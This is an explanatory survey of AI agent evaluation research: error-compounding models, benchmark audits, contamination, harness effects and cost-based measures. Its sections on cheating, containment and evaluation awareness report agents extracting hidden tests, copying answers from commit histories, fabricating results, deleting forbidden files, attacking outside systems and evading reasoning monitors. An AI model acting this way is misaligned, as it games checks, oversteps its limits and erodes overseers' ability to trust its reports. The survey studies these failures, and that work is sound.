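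The usual reason to expect more failures on longer tasks is that errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 36.6%. More generally, if each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s* is

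*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% success rate, the task length *H* is 69 steps when the per-step accuracy *p* is 99% and 693 steps when *p* is 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that single-step tests can make progress look slower than it is. The gain of 0.9 percentage points looks small on such a test, but it makes the achievable task about ten times as long.

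### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied similar reasoning to METR's original data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human task time. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive sample decays, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. If *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon, the success rate is

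*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work may fail a two-day task. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The constant-rate model also fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. A constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data are.

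The prediction is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. No constant failure rate fits both measurements. At the rate implied by the 50% horizon, the model would pass 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than 80%. If the rate is instead calculated from the 80% horizon, the model has a half-life of 84 minutes and would pass only 9% of 289-minute tasks rather than 50%.

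METR's penalty on steep curves exaggerated the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, but the corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 are still about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. For that model, too, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon more than three times as long as METR's.

### Falling failure rates or mixed tasks

Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Hamilton (2026) had persuaded him that an agent's chance of failing in each further minute falls as a task goes on. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, *k*, to the constant-rate model. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if it is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6. For people, *k* was about 0.37, so their success rate declines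 more slowly on very long tasks than that of an agent with the same 50% horizon.

With *k* at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is about 44 minutes, which closes most of the gap. Ord had expected the model to have a more human-like *k* because its 50% horizon was so long compared with its 80% horizon. He was puzzled that its estimated *k* was close to other models' instead, although he notes that there is little data on any single model.

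A falling rate isn't needed to explain the gap. Ord had pointed out in his original paper that some tasks may be harder than others of the same length, and that averaging them would make the failure rate appear to fall even if it was constant within every task. Suppose that, at every length, 70% of tasks are of a kind for which the agent's half-life is ten hours, while the other 30% are of a kind for which it is only 20 minutes:

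| Human task time | Success on the easier 70% | Success on the harder 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 97% | 39% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 72% | below 0.01% | 50% |

The averages match both of Opus 4.5's measured horizons. Once tasks take a few hours, the agent almost always fails the harder ones, so making tasks even longer lowers its success rate only on the easier ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out when METR's curves can't show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant or rises during a task. Any curve of METR's form with a *β* of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or equally from tasks on which the rate rises. Measuring the same curve better wouldn't distinguish between the two. In Zhao's model, a *β* above 1 is possible only if the failure rate rises. The estimated *β* was 1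 or less for 19 of the 20 models that Zhao examined on Time Horizon 1.1, but for only 17 of 32 on the original suite.

Repeated runs of the same task show how much tasks differ. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, however varied the tasks are. Zhao found that double successes were more common than this in METR's data. For the median leading model on Time Horizon 1.1, two successes at a one-hour task were about as likely as one success at an 86-minute task. Taken at face value, this means the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves suggest.

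The result is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the uncertainty intervals for all ten leading models included a constant failure rate. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If difficulty instead grows faster than the time a person needs, the data would look the same even if the failure rate stayed constant during a run. The analysis does show that METR's curves are not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

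The simple calculation also fails when agents can recover from mistakes, because it treats every error as fatal. If the agent in the 100-step example repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing rises from 36.6% to 60.6%, and if it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 90.5%. Programmers make many mistakes but still finish long projects because tests and error messages expose many of them in time. Ord suggested that better recovery might explain why METR's contractors still succeeded on more than 20% of the longest tasks, when a constant rate predicted about 6% at 12 hours. But the contractors also varied in ability, which has the same effect as mixing tasks of different difficulty.

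### One simple task made longer

To separate length from difficulty, Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is equally easy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to many common five-letter words. In each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the instructions and all the facts it needs, any failure comes from carrying out the steps.

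Most of the models Sinha and colleagues tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main experiment had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until about turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake didn't make all the later turns count as wrong.

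The decline in accuracy had two plausible causes. The text in front of the model gets longer with every turn, and models often do worse with long texts. The text also accumulates the model's own mistakes, and because language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, those mistakes might make further errors more likely. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

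Length alone reduced accuracy, which was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn even when the record contained no mistakes. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added mistakes. Larger models coped better with length, and three of the largest were nearly perfect on turn 100 if their record was clean, but they remained vulnerable to their own errors.

Models trained to reason before answering did not lose accuracy because of earlier mistakes. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning made no reference to those answers. For models that answered directly, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

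Reasoning also let models do far more within a single turn. The researchers gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The large models that answered directly managed no more than six words, while GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake in 10,000 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000, so both would score almost 100% on a test of single additions.

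These models date from 2025, and addition is very different from office work. Agents usually have several reasonable actions to choose from and can undo some of their mistakes, but the addition task allows neither. Sinha and colleagues report that earlier errors also make later ones more likely in more realistic tests, which cover web shopping and household tasks. It is less clear that reasoning models resist this effect as well there as they do in addition. An agent that repairs a program has to rely on its own earlier changes, so it can't avoid the effect by ignoring them.

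### Realistic tasks made longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened more realistic tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026). For websites and simulated robots, they joined separate tasks. For operating systems and databases, they added steps that no solution could skip, typically one or two permission checks or two or three data filters at each level. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet three times at each level.

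Wang, Bai and colleagues found that as tasks grew longer, success stayed level or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply until agents failed nearly every task. If errors only compounded at a constant rate, each added sub-task would multiply the success rate by the same fraction, and the biggest losses in percentage points would come first. They give the example of a simulated robot that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely when a task needs three moves in a row. With a 90% success rate per move, compounding alone would leave it a 73% chance of completing all three.

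The drop came at different task lengths in different settings. Web agents collapsed after very few additions, while agents working on operating systems and databases held up for longer. A developer therefore can't judge how far to trust an agent from a step count alone, without knowing what kind of steps they are. The gap between the two models also shrank after the drop, except on the robot tasks, so a test of only very long tasks would have hidden the difference between them.

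This is good evidence against simple compounding in these tasks, but it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop. A permission check makes a task longer but also adds a new kind of step, and joined tasks require an agent to keep track of several goals. The running-total experiment controls better for such differences but is less realistic.

To find out why agents failed, the researchers had a language model sort the failures into seven overlapping types. They report that planning errors and memory lapses dominate as tasks get longer. One agent had instructions not to modify sensitive system files but later ran a script that deleted one. The instruction was still in the text it was working from, so a larger memory wouldn't have helped.

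The labels deserve some caution because another expert might have sorted many of the failures differently. Two human experts who labelled the same 40 failures reached an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model scored 0.84 against one human, so it can reproduce one person's judgement fairly well.

### Where failed runs go wrong

For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues collected 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems working mostly on research questions. A separate copy of Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure.

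In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further two-thirds of the run. In 42% of all the failed runs, the original fault was a poor decision by an agent that had the information to make a better one. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never performed.

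Such early faults do not necessarily contradict a constant failure rate. An agent with a constant rate and a 50% chance of success would make half of its fatal errors in the first 41% of a task, not the first 18%. But a failed run can continue long after the task is beyond saving, as with the agent that spent 81 turns waiting for a colleague's reply. The extra turns lengthen the run, so the original error looks earlier than it would if measured against the work the task required.

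In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. In 41 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but never fully removed the error. They tended to change the next action but keep the belief that had caused the problem.

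Engineers often save an agent's state at intervals so that they can return to an earlier copy when something goes wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have made the same mistake again. An independent check that read the evidence the agent ignored could have caught the error in 70 runs, but they did not rerun any tasks with such a check.

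Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes, and some successful runs may contain many repaired errors. No one independently labeled the same runs using the study's method. However, an older set of human labels for the 88 runs marked the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Claude's choice was within one step of the human choice in 59% of the runs. It was fairly often earlier, as one would expect if a bad assumption comes first and leads to the decisive mistake.

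Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' decisions. In 26 of the 58 longer runs in that collection, the model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of these 25 failures to a different agent. A simple text search revealed this, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

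### More time and more money

An agent can also fail because it runs out of time or money, and more of either might let it finish. Many published comparisons can't isolate this effect. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, for example, doubled its time limit and repaired some of its tasks in the same release.

RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, was an early attempt to compare people and agents under different time limits. In 2024, agents did better than human experts when both had little time, but the experts moved ahead when both had more. With a single time limit, either side could have looked superior. Those agents are now long out of date, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since done very well on several of the same problems.

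In July 2026, METR (2026) turned this crossing point into a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a result by the same amount. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The costs include human wages, the agent's model usage and computing power for experiments. Unlike a time horizon, the measure accounts for the size of an improvement, not just whether an attempt passes or fails.

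An agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000 and lose on a budget of $10,000, even though the larger budget would pay for ten runs of the agent. To explain this, METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. If agents can reach only the low branches, they pick those apples quickly and cheaply, but a second agent finds none left within reach. People are slower but can reach higher branches.

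METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two prolific contributors told METR that cutting it by a further 1% took about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. A language model's estimates of the effort behind past contributions were similar, and METR settled on about $2,500 for each 1% cut.

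METR then started six agents from a record set in March 2026 and spent roughly $10,000 on each. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because training times vary by chance and the agents had kept the luckiest results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder. At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have made an improvement of about 4%. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

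The dollar figures are very rough. There were only six runs, so most models had a single attempt, and the estimate of human cost depends heavily on two interviews. If a 1% improvement really cost $5,000, the longest horizons could be about twice as high, even though the agents' improvements would be the same. The size of those improvements is therefore the more reliable result. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better harness could reduce this considerably. It doubts that the agents would have gone much further, because their progress had largely levelled off.

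The models' developers also haven't disclosed whether they trained on this competition, and earlier AI contributions may already include some of the improvements that agents could find. The competition's maintainer thought only about 70% of the better agents' changes were fit to adopt. METR tested agents working alone, but a researcher might use one for the cheap improvements and then take over. Models released since then, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, may do better. If an agent's returns no longer diminished faster than a person's, the two curves might never cross, in which case the measure wouldn't apply.

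Cost is a much smaller obstacle on tasks that agents can complete. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as horizons have grown. Ord had suggested that costs might be growing faster than horizons, in which case part of METR's trend would reflect higher spending and agents would be getting less competitive with people.

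At 3% of the human cost, an agent could make about 33 attempts for the price of one human attempt. Extra attempts are worth paying for on tasks where the agent's results vary and a program can pick out the successful run. They add little on tasks that the agent fails every time. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

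## Audits of the tests: faulty graders, cheating and results that do not repeat

When an agent fails the same task on every attempt, the task may be beyond its ability, or the test may be faulty. Some graders reject correct work, which makes agents look weaker than they are. Scores can also be too high, because some tasks have loopholes that let an agent pass without the ability being tested. Researchers can't detect these faults from scores alone, so they audit the tests by reading the tasks, trying out the graders and examining what agents did.

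### Passing without the ability

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned such audits into a checklist with two main conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent has solved the task. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how their designers reported results.

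τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes the agent if the database is the same afterwards as it was before. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that never does anything scores 38%, more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. On this test, an agent with no ability at all starts from 38%, not from zero.

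SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, keeps its tests in a password-protected archive on the computer where the agent works. Replacing a file in the archive doesn't require the password, so an agent could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. A published score alone can't show whether an agent cheated this way, though the flaw doesn't mean that any did.

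The checklist also exposed a weak grader in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications that was still in development. In one kind of attack, the agent uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause and works out its contents from the delays. The grader searched the database's log for the word SLEEP, which could appear there even if the command never ran. According to Zhu and colleagues, this mistake had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

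### Rejecting correct repairs

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to be free of such faults. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that a correct repair didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that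 the problem description didn't mention.

In one problem, the agent must change a program that draws diagrams of Python code so that the diagrams show type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds). The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so an agent can write a working solution and still fail because it gave the function a different name. In another problem, the description covers only one of three faults that the human developers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

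The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult. If the other 362 problems are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the whole set. An agent that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would then score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The test may therefore have contributed more to the slowdown than the models did.

Choosing problems this way also made the audit likely to miss the opposite fault, tests too weak to catch a bad repair, because o3 would probably have passed those problems consistently. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct repair, and report that such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A project's maintainers may also reject a repair that is correct.

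In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the true share could be higher.

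Some of these faults can raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The other faulty tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, have misleading or incomplete instructions, or tests that demand unstated details. If no agent could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair.

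A model could do this by making a good guess, remembering the original repair from its training, or looking it up during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Because some faults raise scores and others lower them, subtracting the broken tasks from a published score doesn't give a corrected one.

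### Answers in the training data

A model has an unfair advantage if its training data included the test's problems or solutions, a problem called *contamination*. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because its problems come from public projects that many companies use for training.

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's researchers had judged almost impossible. One problem came from Django, a popular tool for building websites, and its tests required an `edit_only` setting that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

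To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution to each problem and up to 15 turns to draw details of it from the model being tested. A separate model checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given away too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some solutions or problem descriptions. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one repair after seeing only the problem's ID.

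This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. The 31 near-impossible problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without a memorized repair, and memorization may also have helped it on fair problems. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found far fewer cases, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word.

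A developer can gain an advantage without seeing the exact tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's original tasks are public. Because few tasks fall in the one-to-four-hour range, a company that trained its model on similar topics could noticeably lengthen the model's measured time horizon, perhaps without intending to.

### Three ways to count a cheating agent

An agent can also cheat during the test. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than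 by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, a general-purpose loop of reasoning and action.

The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

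The way an evaluator counts cheating runs can greatly change an agent's measured performance. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at very long tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in ten and cheats in eight. Its success rate is 10% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 17% if the evaluator leaves them out and 50% if the evaluator counts them as successes. Counting them as successes would therefore put the agent's 50% horizon near the length of these tasks, while the other two rules would put it well below.

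Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants the work done within the rules. As a measure of ability, it assumes that the agent couldn't have succeeded honestly, which is too harsh if the agent cheated only because cheating was quicker. It also depends on reviewers catching the cheating, because an undetected cheat still counts as a success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3 hours obtained under this rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview.

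Counting cheating as success means assuming that an agent that found the shortcut could also have done the task. Extracting a hidden answer may take considerable skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. That skill would be useless to someone whose problem has no answer stored on the computer.

Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the agent would have done as well in those runs as in the others. An agent may be most likely to cheat when a task is hardest to solve honestly, in which case leaving out those runs overstates its ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this rule also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

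METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 20 months of progress at the rate METR measured since 2023, so changing the counting rule could easily be mistaken for a breakthrough.

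METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect the amount of cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions.

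The Standard harness treats every company's models alike. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and replaces earlier material with a summary when the text grows too long, a process called *compaction*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
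|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster in the Provider Adapter harness.

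OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

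OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that customers get in its products. This is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to buy the product. ARC Prize prefers to compare models from different companies through an identical interface, and believes that a future AI with general, human-like intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, labeled as such.

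Readers can still confuse scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is still far ahead, but over a third of its 99.9% came from the change of harness.

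Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and harness among the field's most important open problems. There may be no single answer, because a harness feature that helps one model can do little for another. Evaluators can at least test each model in both harnesses and report the difference.

### Why a repeated test gives a different score

Even with the same model and harness, chance can move a score by several points. Suppose a test has 66 tasks, as Terminal-Bench 4.0 does, and an agent always solves 30, never solves 16 and solves each of the other 20 half the time. On average it solves 40 tasks, or 61%, but in any one pass it could easily solve as few as 36 (55%) or as many as 44 (67%). Averaging five passes cuts the typical error from 3.4 percentage points to 1.5, but costs five times as much. A company that publishes only its best pass will usually overstate what the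 agent can do.

A limit on elapsed time also makes results vary, because an agent gets less done when the servers running the model are slow. A token limit is easier to reproduce but penalises models that write more. METR uses both kinds of limit and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which agents couldn't complete WebArena tasks because the websites restricted how often they could be used. They advise evaluators to detect such interruptions and stop the run so that it doesn't count as a failure of the model.

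Tests that use live websites can break when the sites change. By 2025, such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of the original OSWorld, because the grader looked for parts of pages that had moved or disappeared. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Since 13 out of 46 is 28%, the agent could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have passed all 13 tasks, so the estimate is best treated as an upper limit.

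Designers can repair such a test, but old and new scores may then not be comparable, as with Terminal-Bench's successive versions. Rerunning the older model on the new version would make the comparison possible, but its developer may have withdrawn the model. Outsiders then cannot run it again unless the developer has released its weights, the numbers that define the model.

Outsiders may not be able to repeat a test of a current model either. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version of the model. Most of METR's tasks are also private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents other researchers from inspecting the instructions and graders. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, so OpenAI could audit them and others can check OpenAI's examples, but this is also how the problems got into the models' training data.

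### Realism against containment

Tests are most realistic when agents have the tools and access they would have in a real job, including the internet. But an agent with internet access can look up the solution to a task, and its mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, agents under evaluation reached real systems outside their tests on several occasions.

A closed environment is safer and easier to reset, but weak containment can distort the score. One CVE-Bench task asked the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The agent was on the same network as that server and could contact it directly, and the grader counted this as a successful attack. Zhu and colleagues report that agents' success rates fell by 10% when the designers blocked this route.

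Closed environments have their own drawback, because simulated companies and invented customers may help a model recognise that it is in a test. This spoils a measurement of ability if the model then deliberately underperforms, known as *sandbagging*, or looks for weaknesses in the grader instead of doing the task. The measurement can still be valid if the model performs as well as it can. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about the evaluation environment, which may have helped it find shortcuts.

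Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of how an agent behaves. After agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

The improvement may be real, but Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised the test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without any visible sign in its reasoning. The post also quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this awareness and was better in some tests at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. A score of zero is therefore harder to interpret than it would be for a model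 that couldn't tell a test from real work.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It might worry more if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that traditional tests before release cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

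### What better tests cost

Some useful checks need only a few runs. A single pass with an agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem with τ-bench's airline tasks. Terminal-Bench's reviewers also use an agent told to cheat, which can reveal loopholes in a few more runs. A reference solution, however, won't reveal tests that are too strict. The original repair in the Python diagram problem passes its own tests because the programmers who wrote them knew what they had called the function.

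Finding that kind of fault usually takes people who can judge whether a different solution is also correct, and their time is expensive. OpenAI's 2024 review required about 5,100 assessments and still missed at least 82 faulty problems. The later audit of 138 problems took at least 828 more assessments.

AI auditors are cheaper but miss some faults. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the AI-agent process found about a fifth fewer broken tasks than the engineers. The gap was largest for tests that covered too little, which the AI-agent process identified as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. AI auditors may still be the only practical choice for very large collections. Yang and colleagues used a language model to screen terminal tasks for training. At one stage it accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline. Many of the problems were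 in the wording, and the researchers repaired 6,875 tasks by changing only the instructions.

Evaluators can prevent some cheating by running the grader on a separate computer or in a separate container, as Terminal-Bench does. This takes extra engineering and doesn't stop an agent from finding the answer online. To catch the remaining cheating, METR searches the records of runs with language models and keywords, and then several people review the suspicious ones. These reviews make each evaluation take longer.

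New, private tasks are the best protection against contamination, but someone has to pay experts to write them, and outside researchers have to trust that the graders work. Publishing a sample, as METR does, lets others check some of the tasks but also exposes those tasks to future models.

Testing each model under several conditions makes scores easier to interpret but can be expensive. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at six effort settings, and the 12 scores cost about $359,000 in total. Five runs of each of the 12 combinations would cost about $1.8 million.

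## Long computer work graded by experts

SWE-bench accepts a code change if it passes the developers' tests. METR compared those results with the judgments of maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project. According to the software blog emptysqua.re, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some broke the project's conventions, some damaged unrelated code, and some didn't really fix the bug.

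If the same share held for an agent that passes 60% of SWE-bench tasks, maintainers would merge its work on only about 30%. Earlier audits found that agents had passed about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without correctly fixing the fault. The two figures come from different agents, but the gap suggests that many of the rejected changes fixed the fault but had other problems. As emptysqua.re points out, human contributors often need several rounds of comments before a maintainer accepts their work, and an agent might also succeed after revising a rejected change.

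Tests can check a code change, but a market report, a set of building plans or a research proposal can take many acceptable forms, and only someone in the trade may notice what is wrong with it. An evaluator can ask such an expert to compare the agent's work with a professional's, check it against a list of requirements, or decide whether they would accept it as it stands. The choice of method can change the result, because work can meet most of the requirements and still be unacceptable.

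### Blind comparison with a professional

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, with tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. An experienced professional and a model each do the task. A second professional from the same occupation then compares the two results without knowing which is which, and rates the model's as better than, as good as, or worse than the professional's. In the launch results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

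With this method, nobody has to define in advance what makes a legal brief good, and graders can't mark a product down merely because an AI made it, unless its style reveals this. But a product can win a comparison without being usable, because one of two flawed reports will usually be better than the other.

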